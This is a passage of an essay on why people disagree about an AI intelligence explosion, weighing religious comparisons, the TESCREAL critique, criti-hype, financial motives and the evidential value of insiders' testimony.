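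The remaining disagreement was about how to reason. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both starting points are reasonable, and no measurement made before 2030 is likely to show which fits AI better. One sceptic remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", so the practical gap may be smaller than the difference between the two groups' estimates.

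The sample was tiny, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the result does not show how opinions are distributed. But it is good evidence that more discussion alone will not settle the matter.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, reach a similar conclusion by reading the arguments. They think people disagree less about the technology than about how history works, and they point out that confidence in acceleration is older than the computer. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Their account fits the eight-week study well, but it fits the dispute about whether AI is already speeding up AI research less well, since METR could study that with a company's data.

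### Faith in the singularity

People's motives might explain the disagreement if their arguments don't. The oldest explanation of this kind is that singularitarian belief is religion in disguise. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western inventors had hoped since the Middle Ages to recover the perfection Adam lost, and that AI researchers had inherited the wish to free an immortal mind from its body. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a closer comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses describe a corrupt world that is about to end and a new one in which the faithful receive purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, where computers take the place of heaven.

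The anthropologist Beth Singler studied believers directly. At a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain, she heard speakers promise to phase out suffering through technology and describe a future among the stars. On the online forum LessWrong, she found dread. A user there had suggested in 2010 that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. Some readers found the idea, called Roko's basilisk, distressing. Singler compared it with Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God in case he exists.

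Kurzweil answers comparisons to religion with a joke. Asked in a documentary whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." Yudkowsky insisted from the start that the singularity was a secular idea. A better reply is that a warning can sound like apocalyptic prophecy and still be true. In the 1950s, people warned that existing nuclear weapons could suddenly end the world, and that only a change of heart could prevent it.

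Comparing singularitarianism to religion works best as a criticism of claims that no evidence could overturn. Kurzweil, for example, has called the singularity humanity's "destiny" and expects intelligence to spread until it fills the universe. The comparison fits *AI 2027* poorly, because its forecasters published dates, graded their own predictions and revised their estimates when the evidence changed.

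### TESCREAL and criti-hype

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give a political explanation. In a 2024 article they argued that the race to build AGI comes from a bundle of related ideologies, which they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism hopes to spread intelligence through space, and longtermism gives great moral weight to people in the far future. Their argument has a historical part and a practical one:

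1. The movements overlap in members, money and ideas, and all hope that technology will produce something better than present-day humanity.
2. This hope descends from twentieth-century eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society.
3. The movements have kept some of the eugenicists' attitudes, such as ranking people by intelligence.
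4. Their goal of a machine that can do everything leads to systems that nobody can test properly, whereas engineers can test a system built for one defined purpose.

James Hughes, a transhumanist on the political left, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that the TESCREAL account resembles a conspiracy theory because it treats groups with very different politics as a single movement. This is partly fair, since the bundle includes both people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and people who want to ban it. But Gebru and Torres are right about the overlap, which also affects research on the subject. For example, the concerned side in the eight-week study came largely through one of these movements.

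An idea's origins are weak evidence for or against its truth. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics while promoting eugenics, and correlation coefficients are still valid. Likewise, Huxley's beliefs have no bearing on whether Good's loop works. The fourth step is the strongest because it does not depend on the history.

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology and warns of frightening consequences. A critic who warns that an app controls people's minds, for example, tells advertisers what the company wants them to hear. Vinsel advises checking that a technology can do what its makers claim before worrying about the consequences. By late 2026, AI systems had passed that check for mathematics and much of programming, so warnings based on those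 abilities are not criti-hype.

### Money and pride

People who work for AI companies own shares or earn salaries that depend on others believing AI is important. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks financial interest also explains some warnings about AI, and has called the company chiefs who give them "self-interested opportunists" who want regulations that would keep out new competitors.

One reply came from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon also said that executives tone down their fears in public. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support tools for deliberately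 pacing automated AI development. Andreessen could say that signing takes little sacrifice and that a slowdown might protect the leading companies. Giving up a job at Anthropic is a much larger sacrifice, so the resignation is better evidence of sincerity.

Sincerity does not remove the bias, however. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join an AI company than people who think it overrated, so a company could be full of honest believers even if the belief were false. Williams adds, in the companies' favour, that they sell a technology people can see working, unlike Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for fraud over blood tests that did not work.

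Deniers have motives as well. Turing suspected in 1950 that intellectuals would be especially reluctant to accept thinking machines, because they value thinking most and base their sense of superiority on it. There is a hint of this in the 2023 survey, in which Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to name an existing occupation that would be among the last machines could take over. The largest group of answers, 91, named computing and mathematical jobs, which turned out to be among the first kinds of work that AI did well.

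The researchers may simply have understood the difficulties of their own work better than those of other people's work. Threatened pride also does not always lead to denial. The Fields medallists who protested in September 2026 had more to lose than almost anyone, yet they openly accepted that AI could solve major problems.

### When a motive matters

Explaining why someone holds a belief does not show that it is false. A drug company wants its new drug to work, and sometimes it does. Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in mood, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". If that is why he worries, his worry is poor evidence that AI is dangerous, but it is not evidence that AI is safe.

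A speaker's motives matter when people have to take the speaker's word. Outsiders have to do this when an executive says that an unreleased model is astonishing, whereas anyone can check a published argument, such as Chalmers's or Thorstad's, without trusting its author. The executive's remark is evidence only to the extent that the executive would have been less likely to make it if it were false.

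Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is close to automating its research, and the company's chief executive then says that it is. If the executive would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the outsider's estimate should rise only to 22%. If the claim came instead from a prominent sceptic, who would say so 30% of the time when it was true and 5% of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise from 20% to 60%.

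The most useful testimony goes against the speaker's interests or earlier opinions. Examples are Gowers's admission that language models had removed one of his group's main reasons for existing, and Anthropic's statement in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. A track record is even more useful, because readers can use it to measure a speaker's bias instead of guessing at it. Todd's finding suggests allowing up to three times as long as company leaders say, at least for forecasts a few months ahead, but nobody has a track record of forecasting intelligence explosions.
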